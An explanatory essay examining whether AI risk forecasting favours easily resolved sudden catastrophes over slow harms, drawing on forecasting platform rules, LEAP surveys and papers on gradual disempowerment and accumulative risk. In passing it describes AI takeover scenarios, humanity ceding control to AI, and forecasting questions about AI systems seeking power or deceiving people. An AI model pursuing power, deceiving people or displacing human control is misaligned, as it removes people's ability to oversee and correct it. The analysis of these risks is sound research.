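# Streetlight bias toward sudden catastrophes in AI risk forecasting

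## Forecasting questions and two kinds of AI harm

Researchers and officials who want to know how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) may become often turn to forecasts, which are probabilities that people assign to specific future events. Forecasting platforms and tournaments collect these probabilities. Their organizers need questions whose answers someone can check later, and it is much easier to check whether a sudden AI disaster has happened than whether humans have slowly lost influence over the economy or the state. Streetlight bias means studying what is easy to measure instead of what matters most. In AI forecasting, it would mean asking about sudden disasters because they are easy to check, and learning little about slower harms that may be just as serious.

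Two questions about 2035 show the difficulty. One is *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The answer is Yes if, by 31 December 2035, a government, court, regulator, accident investigator or major international body has publicly blamed a deployed AI system for at least 1,000 deaths, or a major news organization has credibly reported such a finding. At one point traders put the chance at 73%.

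Whether humans still steer their own institutions at the end of 2035 is harder to resolve than a question about deaths. Parliaments will presumably still sit, but their members may vote on bills that AI systems drafted and rely on AI summaries of evidence that other AI systems wrote. Observers would disagree about whether people were steering or only approving what AI systems produced. No court or newspaper report could settle this, so a forecasting platform would have no way to declare an answer and little reason to host the question.

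### How a forecasting question works

Whoever writes a forecasting question decides in advance what would count as Yes, which sources can establish it, and when the deadline is. Forecasters then submit probabilities and revise them as news arrives. After the deadline, an administrator resolves the question by comparing events with the criteria and declaring the answer. On Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, the users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) opened one question in the AI safety category on 23 May 2023. It closed on 31 December 2024 and resolved No on 15 January 2025, against a community forecast of about 1%. It took nearly twenty months to resolve, a short time for a question about AI risk.

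Death tolls and dollar losses suit this procedure because they come in units. The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage in 2021 dollars, and at one point 135 forecasters had a median of 75%. A companion Metaculus question has the same cause and deadline but a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, and 36 forecasters had a median of 25%. The two groups differ in size and may have answered at different times, so the gap is only a rough guide to how fast expectations fall as the disaster grows. Still, a question writer can raise or lower these thresholds and everyone understands the change, while human influence over institutions has no comparable unit to adjust.

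Resolution makes scoring possible. A common rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles every figure.) The scoring rule is "proper", meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25.

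All of this requires a value of *o* that people accept as 1 or 0. The question about steering institutions does not provide one, so the formula cannot be computed, forecasters get no feedback, and the organizer cannot tell a skilled forecaster from one who is merely confident.

Questions about human extinction have a different problem. Their criteria are very clear, but nobody would be left to collect the winnings if the answer were Yes. The easiest questions to run are therefore about discrete catastrophes, which are medium-sized harms that happen as datable events, such as an attack or a mass-casualty accident. Even a forecaster who worries mainly about a sudden AI takeover has to work partly from smaller events that people would survive and count.

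### The streetlight and the four claims

The streetlight image comes from an old joke. The earliest printed version identified in *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013) appeared in the *Boston Herald* on 24 May 1924. In it, a police officer finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight, looking for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. The man is searching in the square because the light is better there. In later versions he is a drunk under a lamppost. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the story to criticize behavioral scientists, calling it "the principle of the drunkard's search". Noam Chomsky interpreted it more kindly, saying that science looks where the light is because it can't look anywhere else.

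The joke fits AI forecasting imperfectly. The man in Copley Square knows where he dropped his money, whereas nobody knows where the greatest danger from AI lies. If sudden catastrophe really is the larger danger, most of the questions belong there, and the good light is a piece of luck. A lopsided set of questions is therefore not yet evidence of bias. The charge of bias needs a chain of four claims:

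1. **Selection favors resolvable events.** Platforms, tournaments and survey designers prefer questions they can resolve, and so pass over slow harms. Criteria can shut such harms out explicitly: in Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, deaths and losses count only if they fall within a three-day period.
2. **Portfolios tilt.** A question portfolio is the whole set of questions that a platform, tournament or survey asks on a subject. Because of the selection, portfolios on AI risk hold more about discrete catastrophes, and less about slow harms, than the stakes would justify.
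3. **Estimates suffer.** The missing questions distort the probabilities that people give or take away, so that they overrate sudden events or underrate slow ones.
4. **Priorities follow.** Funders, companies and governments act on the distorted estimates and neglect the slow harms.

Any of these may be false. Question writers may find good measurable stand-ins for slow harms. A portfolio may lean toward sudden events for sound reasons, such as a higher probability of disaster or a better chance of preventing one. Forecasters may keep slow harms in mind even when nobody asks about them. The people who set priorities may largely ignore forecasts. If so, their priorities could still be skewed, but forecasting questions would not be the cause.

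### Gradual disempowerment

The charge of streetlight bias would matter little if all serious AI harms were sudden. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025) makes the most systematic case that one is slow. The term refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any single takeover event. One of the paper's six authors, Deger Turan, listed the forecasting platform Metaculus as an affiliation.

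Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, cultures and states currently serve people tolerably well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human labor and thought to function, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to this dependence, which they think people overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. If AI removes the dependence, deliberate steering also weakens, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer who can use AI instead.

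Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for labor has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. People have money to spend chiefly because someone needs their work. If AI does nearly all of that work more cheaply, households stop earning that income, and production stops following what they want. This can happen without any company intending it, as companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that hand decisions to faster systems, and young people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish.

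Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment, which is worse. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer than ever while their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. Standard statistics could look excellent for much of this transition. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first phase of automation and collapse before automation is complete.

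Kulveit and colleagues base their account of culture on evolutionary theory. Ideas and customs have always needed human hosts to spread, so an ideology that ruined its hosts tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems produce, select and pass on much of what people read and watch, an ideology can keep spreading even if it ruins the people who hold it. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing Chat produced in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people could then bring out similar behavior in other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues judge the harm from Sydney to be small, but are interested in it as a cultural pattern that spread because machines reproduce it easily.

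States have also needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That need gave rulers a reason to fund schools and extend rights, and it meant that police and soldiers could refuse orders. Political scientists call one partial exception the "rentier state", a government that lives on oil or similar revenue and can therefore be less responsive to its people. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI systems for policing would resemble one. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI advice about which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws mean.

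Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another moves the weakness somewhere else. If wages collapse, for example, the state can redistribute, but citizens who live on state payments no longer fund the state. They lose the leverage that taxpayers had, while the state gains leverage over them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can spend their gains on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that these losses of influence could reinforce one another until people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and that extinction could plausibly follow.

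The case that the risk is substantial rests on mechanism and historical analogy, with no numerical estimate. It depends heavily on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role, and on people failing to coordinate against the result. Critics also dispute that this is a separate risk from AI takeover. The narrower question for forecasting is what a forecaster would watch for, and when, if the thesis were true.

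Kulveit and colleagues describe few events that forecasters could assign dates to. In their account, many small shifts add up without any single advance in AI being necessary, and many of those shifts look like improvements to the people who adopt them. Legislatures, courts and markets keep operating under their old names. Kulveit and colleagues list finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research problem, and they note that observers lack outside reference points for judging how well a whole society serves its members. They also warn that the process may cause harms that people cannot easily recognize in advance.

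Forecasters can still date the end of such a process. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to advanced AI in a way that ends in extinction. He placed most of that probability on the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. His forecast shows that forecasters can assign a numerical probability to a catastrophe with a slow cause, but the dates are for the deaths. The loss of influence that made those deaths unavoidable would have happened years earlier, and no resolver would have recorded it.

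### Decisive and accumulative risk

A year earlier, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) drew a related distinction among existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Decisive risk is the possibility that an abrupt, large-scale event causes such an outcome, typically through a superintelligent system pursuing the wrong goal. Accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

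Kasirzadeh calls the decisive view conventional and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who understands catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and sets aside combinations of events that are bad in sum. This suggests another explanation for the pattern in the first of the four claims. If influential theorists already define catastrophe as an event, question writers may ask about events because they have read the theorists, and the demand for clean resolution may add little. Either explanation would produce a set of questions that favors events. Kasirzadeh adds that a growing number of scholars do not endorse the decisive view.

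To show how accumulation might work, Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. Manipulated media have made public argument nearly impossible, cheap connected devices have exposed homes and power networks to attack, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The thought experiment establishes only that such a path is coherent. In it, the damage comes from the interaction of problems that each looked manageable alone, and the attack is so destructive because those problems had built up for years.

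Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment overlap, and Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh's paper as related work, but the two ideas pose different problems for a forecaster. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with a blackout, which an ordinary forecasting question could cover because it would have a date, a death toll and newspaper reports. Records would probably list it as a cyberattack, though, and omit the decade of decay that made it fatal. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people can lose their say without a blackout or any other breakdown.

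Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulation is too complex to track, and replies that this complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems with critical thresholds and early signs of instability. Kasirzadeh grants that such systems need significant development, and setting the thresholds is outside the paper's scope. A question writer who wanted to cover accumulative risk would therefore have a list of things to watch but no agreed level at which any of them becomes an emergency.

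### Rigor against relevance

Forecasting specialists had anticipated part of this problem before either of these papers. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that forecasting tournaments, as then run, were poorly suited to extreme long-run risks. They described a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Short-run questions resolve quickly and clearly, but their bearing on an existential risk is debatable. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act. Critics had already dismissed the early tournaments as trivial pursuits, an objection that Karger and colleagues accept only in part.

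They propose a mix of questions, some rigorously resolvable but of shaky relevance and others "indisputably relevant albeit of shaky resolvability". Both kinds are needed because a tournament limited to questions about the coming year would reward accuracy on matters that might not be important, while one limited to questions about the fate of humanity couldn't show which forecasters were good.

One of their examples is a fairly slow harm, in which rapid AI progress causes major dislocation among white-collar workers by about 2040. Organizers can ask about indicators instead of waiting for the outcome. Indicators are measurable quantities or events that give evidence about an outcome nobody can yet measure directly. In 2015, experts nominated three early signs of this scenario. They looked for signs that would correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another, so that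 each would add information. Karger and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to ensure that experts choose such signs well. For questions without a timely answer, they propose reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments.

The example also shows why their analysis does not fully cover gradual disempowerment. White-collar employment in 2040 is hard to forecast in 2022, but statisticians can count it once 2040 arrives. A question about human influence over institutions may remain unresolved even then, because people may disagree about whether they still have that influence. Karger and colleagues do discuss questions that no one can ever resolve objectively, but they mostly mean judgments about the forecasting work itself, such as which question is worth asking or which explanation is most convincing. They say less about contested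 descriptions of society.

Karger and colleagues' report is a research proposal, and they describe their central expectations about accuracy over long horizons as hypothetical. They argue that the mixed portfolio is a sensible design but do not show that it leads to better decisions. Their standard can be applied without deciding which danger is greater. On this view, even someone who thinks sudden catastrophe is by far the more likely outcome has reason to include some hard-to-resolve questions about slow harms. The report does not specify how many.

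## How the demand for a clear answer filters out slow harms

Before forecasters can put a probability on an expert's worry about AI, someone has to turn it into a question. That person must name an outcome, find a source that will report it, set a deadline, and decide what would show that AI was the cause. The answer should also be uncertain and arrive soon enough to pay or rank the forecasters. Sudden disasters usually meet most of these requirements, but each step tends to leave out part of a slow harm, and the published question may end up being about something other than the expert's worry.

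### The filter in writing

Question writers mostly apply these standards by judgment, so the standards are hard to study. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had to write them down because they gave the work to AI agents. Their company, FutureSearch, needed questions for testing how well AI models forecast. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 source texts, mostly news articles, and the questions would resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Other agents then graded the drafts. A question needed the top grade for both quality and clarity, and the grader had to be more than 95% confident that an AI agent could resolve it. Grading and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts.

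The agents' instructions tell them to define every important term. Where a term is too hard to define, the instructions suggest asking about something narrower that tends to accompany it. For example, instead of asking about war between China and Taiwan, an agent can ask whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. This substitute is reasonable because such a war would probably involve missiles early on. It is much harder to think of an event that would reliably accompany a loss of human influence over institutions.

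The source that settles the question must exist on the day it resolves. The instructions rule out a question about whether AI investment will pass $150 billion "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar", because such a report might not appear in time. Regular publications are acceptable, so the rule favors harms that statistical agencies and newspapers already track. Kulveit and colleagues list measuring human influence as unfinished research, so a question about it would depend on a data series that nobody publishes yet.

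Deadlines cause trouble even when the source is good. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No, because large institutions move slowly. Slow harms have the same problem, since a forecaster would expect a No after three months whether or not the harm was under way.

Under the instructions, the outcome should also be uncertain. A reasonable forecast should fall between 5% and 95%, ideally between 30% and 70%, and two excellent forecasters should be able to differ by 20 percentage points without either being obviously wrong. This makes sense for a test of skill, since forecasters who all answer 2% are hard to rank. It disfavors questions about slow trends, whose value next quarter is usually easy to guess, but also questions about the largest sudden catastrophes.

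Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (generalists with accurate records in earlier tournaments), show how this happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from LEAP's May and June survey. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if AI progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow, both far below the 5% floor. The survey also asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave that a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%. A question writer who wanted forecasts between 30% and 70% would choose the smaller disaster over both the global catastrophe and the slow trend. LEAP asked about the catastrophe anyway,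 so not every organizer follows the rule. Bosse and colleagues did not enforce it strictly either. They had planned to discard questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few.

Finally, a person should be able to check the answer in about ten minutes. An expert forecaster who carefully resolved 100 of the questions took an average of 13 minutes on each. The agents may change a draft that falls short of these standards. Their instructions treat faithfulness to the original question as desirable but less important than quality, and encourage them to move numerical thresholds to where the outcome is most uncertain. An agent that started from a worry about human influence could follow these instructions perfectly and produce a question about something else.

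Bosse and colleagues were building a test for AI models, not studying AI risk. The test had to finish within months, so their deadlines are much tighter than a platform needs.

### What platforms and markets require

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* make it easier to ask about slow harms. Forecasts ten or more years ahead are among the platform's main interests. Metaculus rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it considers them important enough.

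Metaculus is stricter about definitions. It uses the psychologist Philip Tetlock's test, under which a clairvoyant should be able to say definitively whether a question's criteria had been met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" does poorly on this test, and so does a question about whether an AI will show a goal that its creators did not supply. Metaculus recommends breaking such questions into specific ones. For American decline, it suggests asking whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will exceed 200% of GDP.

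This advice is good but incomplete. Suppose the debt passes 200% of GDP while the economy remains the world's largest. Metaculus can score a forecast on each question, but somebody still has to judge from the answers whether the United States has declined, and that judgment goes unscored.

Agreeing on what caused a harm is harder still. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, written for the platform's moderators, warns against questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words. One of its examples of a bad question is whether any US federal body will conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. Officials under pressure choose vague language, and forecasters then argue about what it meant. Yet an official finding is often the only practical way to settle whether AI caused something. Manifold's question about 1,000 deaths relies on courts, regulators or news organizations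 to assign blame. They can do that for a crash or a cyberattack, but no investigator has the job of explaining a decline in voters' influence over twenty years.

Prediction markets have to pay traders, so they need a way to reach a final answer. On Polymarket, where people trade on outcomes with cryptocurrency, every market has a named source for the answer, an end date and rules for borderline cases. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody disputes it within two hours, the market resolves. After two disputes, holders of a separate cryptocurrency token vote on the answer, and the whole process takes four to six days. In *Can I create my own market?*, Polymarket asks people who suggest a market to name its source and show that others want to trade it. A clearly worded question about a slow harm could therefore still fail for lack of traders.

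Kalshi, an exchange regulated in the United States, is similarly selective. According to *Where markets come from?*, Kalshi requires a reputable source, little risk of manipulation and no encouragement of harmful behavior, and most suggestions fail at this stage. If a source becomes unreliable, Kalshi may replace it, but only with one that is "objective and verifiable". According to *What is the market life cycle*, Kalshi usually determines the result within hours of a market's close and pays about three hours later. A market on human influence in 2060 would suit this business poorly even if a good source existed, because traders would have to wait more than thirty years for their money.

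The markets' rules also exclude some sudden harms, so the filter on regulated markets doesn't always favor sudden catastrophes. A contract that pays out after an attack could give someone a reason to carry one out, or let someone profit from knowing about it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a new procedure that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed in June 2026 for deciding whether certain contracts, including those that involve terrorism, assassination or war, are contrary to the public interest. A market on an AI-assisted terrorist attack might be illegal under such rules, while one on the share of national income paid to workers would raise no such concern.

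### Three claims about disempowerment

Rules alone cannot show how many questions about slow harms people drafted and then abandoned. But a reader can take claims from Kulveit and colleagues and see how well a careful writer could turn them into forecasting questions.

The economic claim is the easiest to turn into a question with a clear answer. A question writer could test whether households are losing their wages, and with them their say over production, by asking whether labor's share of US output will fall from its usual 60% or so to below 45% in any year before 2040. Government statisticians publish the figures regularly, the threshold is clear, and forecasters could reasonably disagree. The question would probably not mention AI, because changes in market power or tax rules might also lower the share, and no source could cleanly separate their effects from AI's.

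A question about labor's share of income leaves out whether production still follows what people want. That share could collapse while citizens live well on dividends and keep firm control of their government. It could also look healthy for years while people lose influence over government or culture. Still, a fall to 45% would be important evidence, and anyone who believes the economic claim should expect such a fall to become more likely.

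One LEAP question bears on the political claim, that governments will neglect citizens they no longer need. Experts forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be classified as authoritarian in the Democracy Index, published by the research firm Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU). China and Russia are classified that way now. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expects the number to stay about the same through 2040, but gives roughly a 25% chance that it reaches four or more if AI progress is rapid.

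This design also means that nobody has to prove AI made a country authoritarian, because forecasters consider how the count would change in a world with rapid AI progress. The indicator covers open repression, but if a country kept holding elections while its politicians left the substance of lawmaking to AI, the EIU might continue to classify it as a democracy.

The cultural claim, that AI could spread ideologies that ruin the people who hold them, loses most of its content when it is turned into a forecasting question. A question writer could use an annual survey to ask how many adults get news from chatbots, but that would measure use of the technology, which the claim takes for granted, and leave out the harm. To measure the harm, someone would have to decide which popular ideas are bad for their believers. Bosse and colleagues' graders check whether ten people who read the question and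 its source would broadly agree on the answer, and ten people plainly would not agree on which ideas are harmful.

None of these questions covers the claim that makes the thesis an existential worry, which is that the losses reinforce one another until people cannot reverse them. Whether people could still recover control depends on what would happen if they tried. A statistical agency can record that they have not recovered it, but that is weak evidence that they couldn't.

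### The 10% threshold

Definitions of catastrophe can exclude slow harms even when the outcome is death and the forecast covers many decades. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute counts a global catastrophe if more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by the end of it. Its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT, 2022) also used a threshold of more than 10% of humans dying within five years. LEAP forecasters consider horizons as distant as 2100, which leaves time for a process that takes decades, but the process counts only if deaths reach the threshold within a single five-year period.

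Consider a population that shrinks by 1.5% a year. After *t* years, the fraction that remains is

(1 − 0.015)^*t*

A population that shrinks by 1.5% a year loses about 7% of its people in five years and 53% in fifty. A world of eight billion people would fall below four billion without ever losing 10% in five years.

The definition excludes a decline caused by falling births for a more basic reason, because it counts only deaths among people who were alive at the start. Changing the criterion to total population would account for births, but the five-year window would still exclude slow declines. A population that shrinks by 2% a year loses 9.6% in five years, just under the threshold, and 64% in fifty.

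Suppose instead that AI caused extra deaths at a rate of 1.5% of the population each year, or about 120 million people in the first year. The toll over five years would be about 7%, again below the threshold. But roughly 60 million people die in an ordinary year, and including their deaths would raise the total to about 11%, which is above the threshold. The published definition does not specify whether ordinary deaths count. This hardly matters for a sudden catastrophe that kills a third of humanity, but it could determine whether a slow one qualifies.

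There are sensible reasons to leave a gradual fall in population out of a catastrophe question. People may choose to have fewer children, and it would be hard to establish how much AI influenced that choice. The five-year window also keeps forecasters thinking about the same kind of event. But a low LEAP forecast is only about fast mass death, so it is no reassurance to anyone who worries about a slow decline or about a world where people survive without any influence.

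### The case for strict questions

Without these rules, it can be unclear how a forecasting question should resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear how the bet should resolve because nobody had defined "regularly" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to step in. Human influence over the state is much harder to define than restaurant sales of cultured meat.

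Careful drafting reduces such trouble but doesn't end it. Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* describes two markets on the same event that confused traders because one accepted a non-binding agreement and the other required formal documentation. Platforms sometimes annul, or cancel, a question because they cannot resolve it fairly. Bosse and colleagues estimate that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. They estimate about 4% for their own questions, although that rests on only three annulments in a sample of 100. If platforms dropped their standards, they would presumably have to annul many more.

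Vague claims are also very hard to prove wrong. Someone who predicts that humans will lose "meaningful" influence by 2035 can cite almost any bad news as confirmation, while a skeptic can reply that elections are still taking place. Neither has to admit a mistake, so neither learns much. Under strict criteria, believers in gradual disempowerment have to name something they expect and their critics don't. The labor share question suggests that they can, but if they couldn't name anything, that would be a fair reason to doubt the thesis.

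According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a proxy can be fine if it gives substantial information about the thing people care about. News reports are a good way to resolve a question about who won an election because they are nearly always right. For slow harms, nobody has established a comparable link between the available statistics and human influence.

A precisely worded question about a sudden event can also miss the point. LEAP forecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.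 Someone who wanted to know whether governments would step in might find that ruling too narrow, but anyone can check it against the criterion.

*Systematizing Epistemics* points out that a question writer can state a general principle and set up a procedure for deciding the details later, instead of writing every detail in advance. For example, a platform could ask whether citizens will still have effective control over legislation in 2035 and appoint a panel to rule on it. This would allow questions that the usual rules exclude. But forecasters would have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the state of the country, and trust the judgment of panelists the platform might not choose for years.

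## What AI question sets contain

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found that most AI questions on forecasting platforms were about what AI systems would be able to do or how much money would go into them. Few were about harm of any kind, though existing question sets should be full of sudden disasters if the demand for a clear answer favors them.

### Questions from experts and from platforms

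McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviews with experts could produce more informative questions than those already on the platforms. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would shift the estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Question writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

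For comparison, the researchers collected questions from forecasting platforms that had a tag such as "AI" or "machine learning" and would resolve in 2027 or later. Because Manifold had many duplicates and low-quality questions, they included only Manifold questions with at least 50 traders. The final set had 265 questions, 253 of them from Metaculus and Manifold.

Three raters sorted the expert questions into their own categories, which McCaslin and colleagues merged statistically into four broad topics. "Acceleration" covers progress in AI capabilities and investment. "Alignment" covers both whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend and research on making them safe. A question could have several topic labels, and the team reported each topic as a share of all labels. Dividing each topic's label count by the number of questions gives the share of questions on that topic, which is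 easier to interpret.

| Topic | Share of labels: experts | Share of labels: platforms | Share of questions: experts | Share of questions: platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 36% | 48% | 59% | 72% |
| Social, political and economic | 24% | 33% | 39% | 49% |
| Alignment | 20% | 12% | 33% | 18% |
| AI harms | 20% | 7% | 33% | 10% |

Only 27 of the 265 platform questions had the harm label, compared with 25 of the 75 expert questions. The platform set tilts toward capability milestones rather than catastrophe, so the charge of bias can only be that too many of its few harm questions concern sudden events. The comparison does not show whether this is so, because the four topics do not separate sudden harms from slow ones.

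Social, political and economic questions made up a larger share on the platforms, but the label is so broad that it doesn't necessarily mean a question covers a slow harm. It includes a platform question about restrictions on computing power and an expert question about whether AI will displace human company by 2070. The expert question resolves Yes if, for example, Americans aged 15 to 64 spend an average of more than five hours a day communicating with a single AI system. That is a slow social change with a measurable threshold, so slow harms can pass the filter when someone sets out to write about them.

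Another expert question, on "administrative disempowerment", shows how turning a slow harm into a forecasting question can change it. The question resolves Yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country shut people out in any of several ways, such as freezing assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, citizens keep their bank accounts and their votes, but politicians need those citizens less.

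The platforms also had few questions about early signs of a sudden AI takeover. Of their 47 alignment questions, two dealt with AI systems that seek power or deceive people, compared with five of the 25 expert questions on alignment. One member of the research team compared 31 expert suggestions about alignment with the platform questions and found only one complete match. An expert had suggested asking about an AI accident that kills more than 100 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and Metaculus already had its question about an AI malfunction on that scale. This match fits the narrower charge because it concerns a discrete catastrophe, but it is a single case rated by one person.

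The expert questions are not a neutral standard for what a portfolio should contain, because 13 of the 21 specialists put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 above 10%, while the median expert in the XPT, the 2022 tournament, gave 3%. The specialists were also naming signs of extinction, so a future in which people survive without influence may not have come up. The platform questions leave out everything due to resolve before 2027, and they date from before August 2024, so a count of today's platforms could differ.

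A count also gives every question the same weight, however many people answer it. The most popular Manifold question in the sample, about AI-made movies, had 1,023 traders, while the minimum for inclusion was 50. For a separate comparison, McCaslin and colleagues chose ten of the most popular yes-or-no questions. These covered movies, chess, robot soccer, reading a novel, the Turing test, brain emulation, human-level machine intelligence, computing restrictions, American opinion on existential risk, and success in aligning superintelligent AI. None was about a harm, but the researchers had excluded questions that asked directly whether AI would cause extinction.

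Popular questions are not always quick or easy to resolve. On 25 July 2024, two of the top five questions on Metaculus were about the world five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. One was whether an AI company would be a military power by then, and the other was how many digital people there would be.

### Sorting questions by how they resolve

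A more direct test of the narrower charge is to sort questions by what an administrator would have to look up to resolve them. Four classes cover nearly all the questions here:

- A datable event happens on a particular day or within a set period, such as an attack, a new law or a mathematical proof.
- A threshold on an index is a line that a published score or statistic may cross, such as a democracy rating low enough to count as authoritarian.
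- A level of a continuous measure is the number itself on a given date, such as the percentage of electricity that AI uses.
- A panel judgment is whatever a chosen group of people says when the organizers ask them.

Two classes of question can use the same measure. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long a human expert would need. In Wave 8 of LEAP, organizers asked when AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks, which is a threshold question, and how long the tasks would be by the end of 2026, which is a level question.

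Sudden disasters are nearly always datable events, and slow harms usually fit one of the other three classes. But some datable events, such as the mathematical proof, are not disasters, so a question's subject matters as well as its class.

The table counts each question once, even if it covers several dates, and excludes requests for written comments. Questions for LEAP's first three waves come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). For later waves, the table includes the questions with results in three Forecasting Research Institute summaries: *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* for Wave 4, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) for Wave 8, and the institute's report on major risks for Wave 9. The last row gives the ten popular platform questions, sorted by subject.

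| Question set | Datable event | Threshold | Level | Panel judgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Waves 1–3 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 4 | 16 |
| LEAP Wave 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| LEAP Wave 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| LEAP Wave 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All LEAP questions counted | 6 | 2 | 17 | 5 | 30 |
| Popular platform questions, 2024 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The platform row could hardly have contained levels, because McCaslin and colleagues chose only yes-or-no questions. Some of its events, such as passing the Turing test, need human judges, and a stricter coder might move them to the last class. The LEAP rows omit Waves 5 to 7, which covered security and geopolitics, the economy, and robotics. The security wave could well include more sudden attacks. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes a Wave 5 question about when AI would beat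 superforecasters on a forecasting test, which adds at least one more threshold.

Of the 30 LEAP questions, 17 are about the level of some quantity, such as test scores, private investment, sales of AI-discovered drugs or the share of ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars. Only six are about a datable event. The first three waves contain no questions about disasters. Their only datable event is AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics.

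### Slow change in LEAP

Several of these levels would help someone watching for gradual disempowerment. In Wave 1, forecasters estimated how the number of jobs would change in selected white-collar, blue-collar and service occupations. In Wave 3, they estimated the share of US work hours that would be assisted by generative AI. The median expert expected 18% by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

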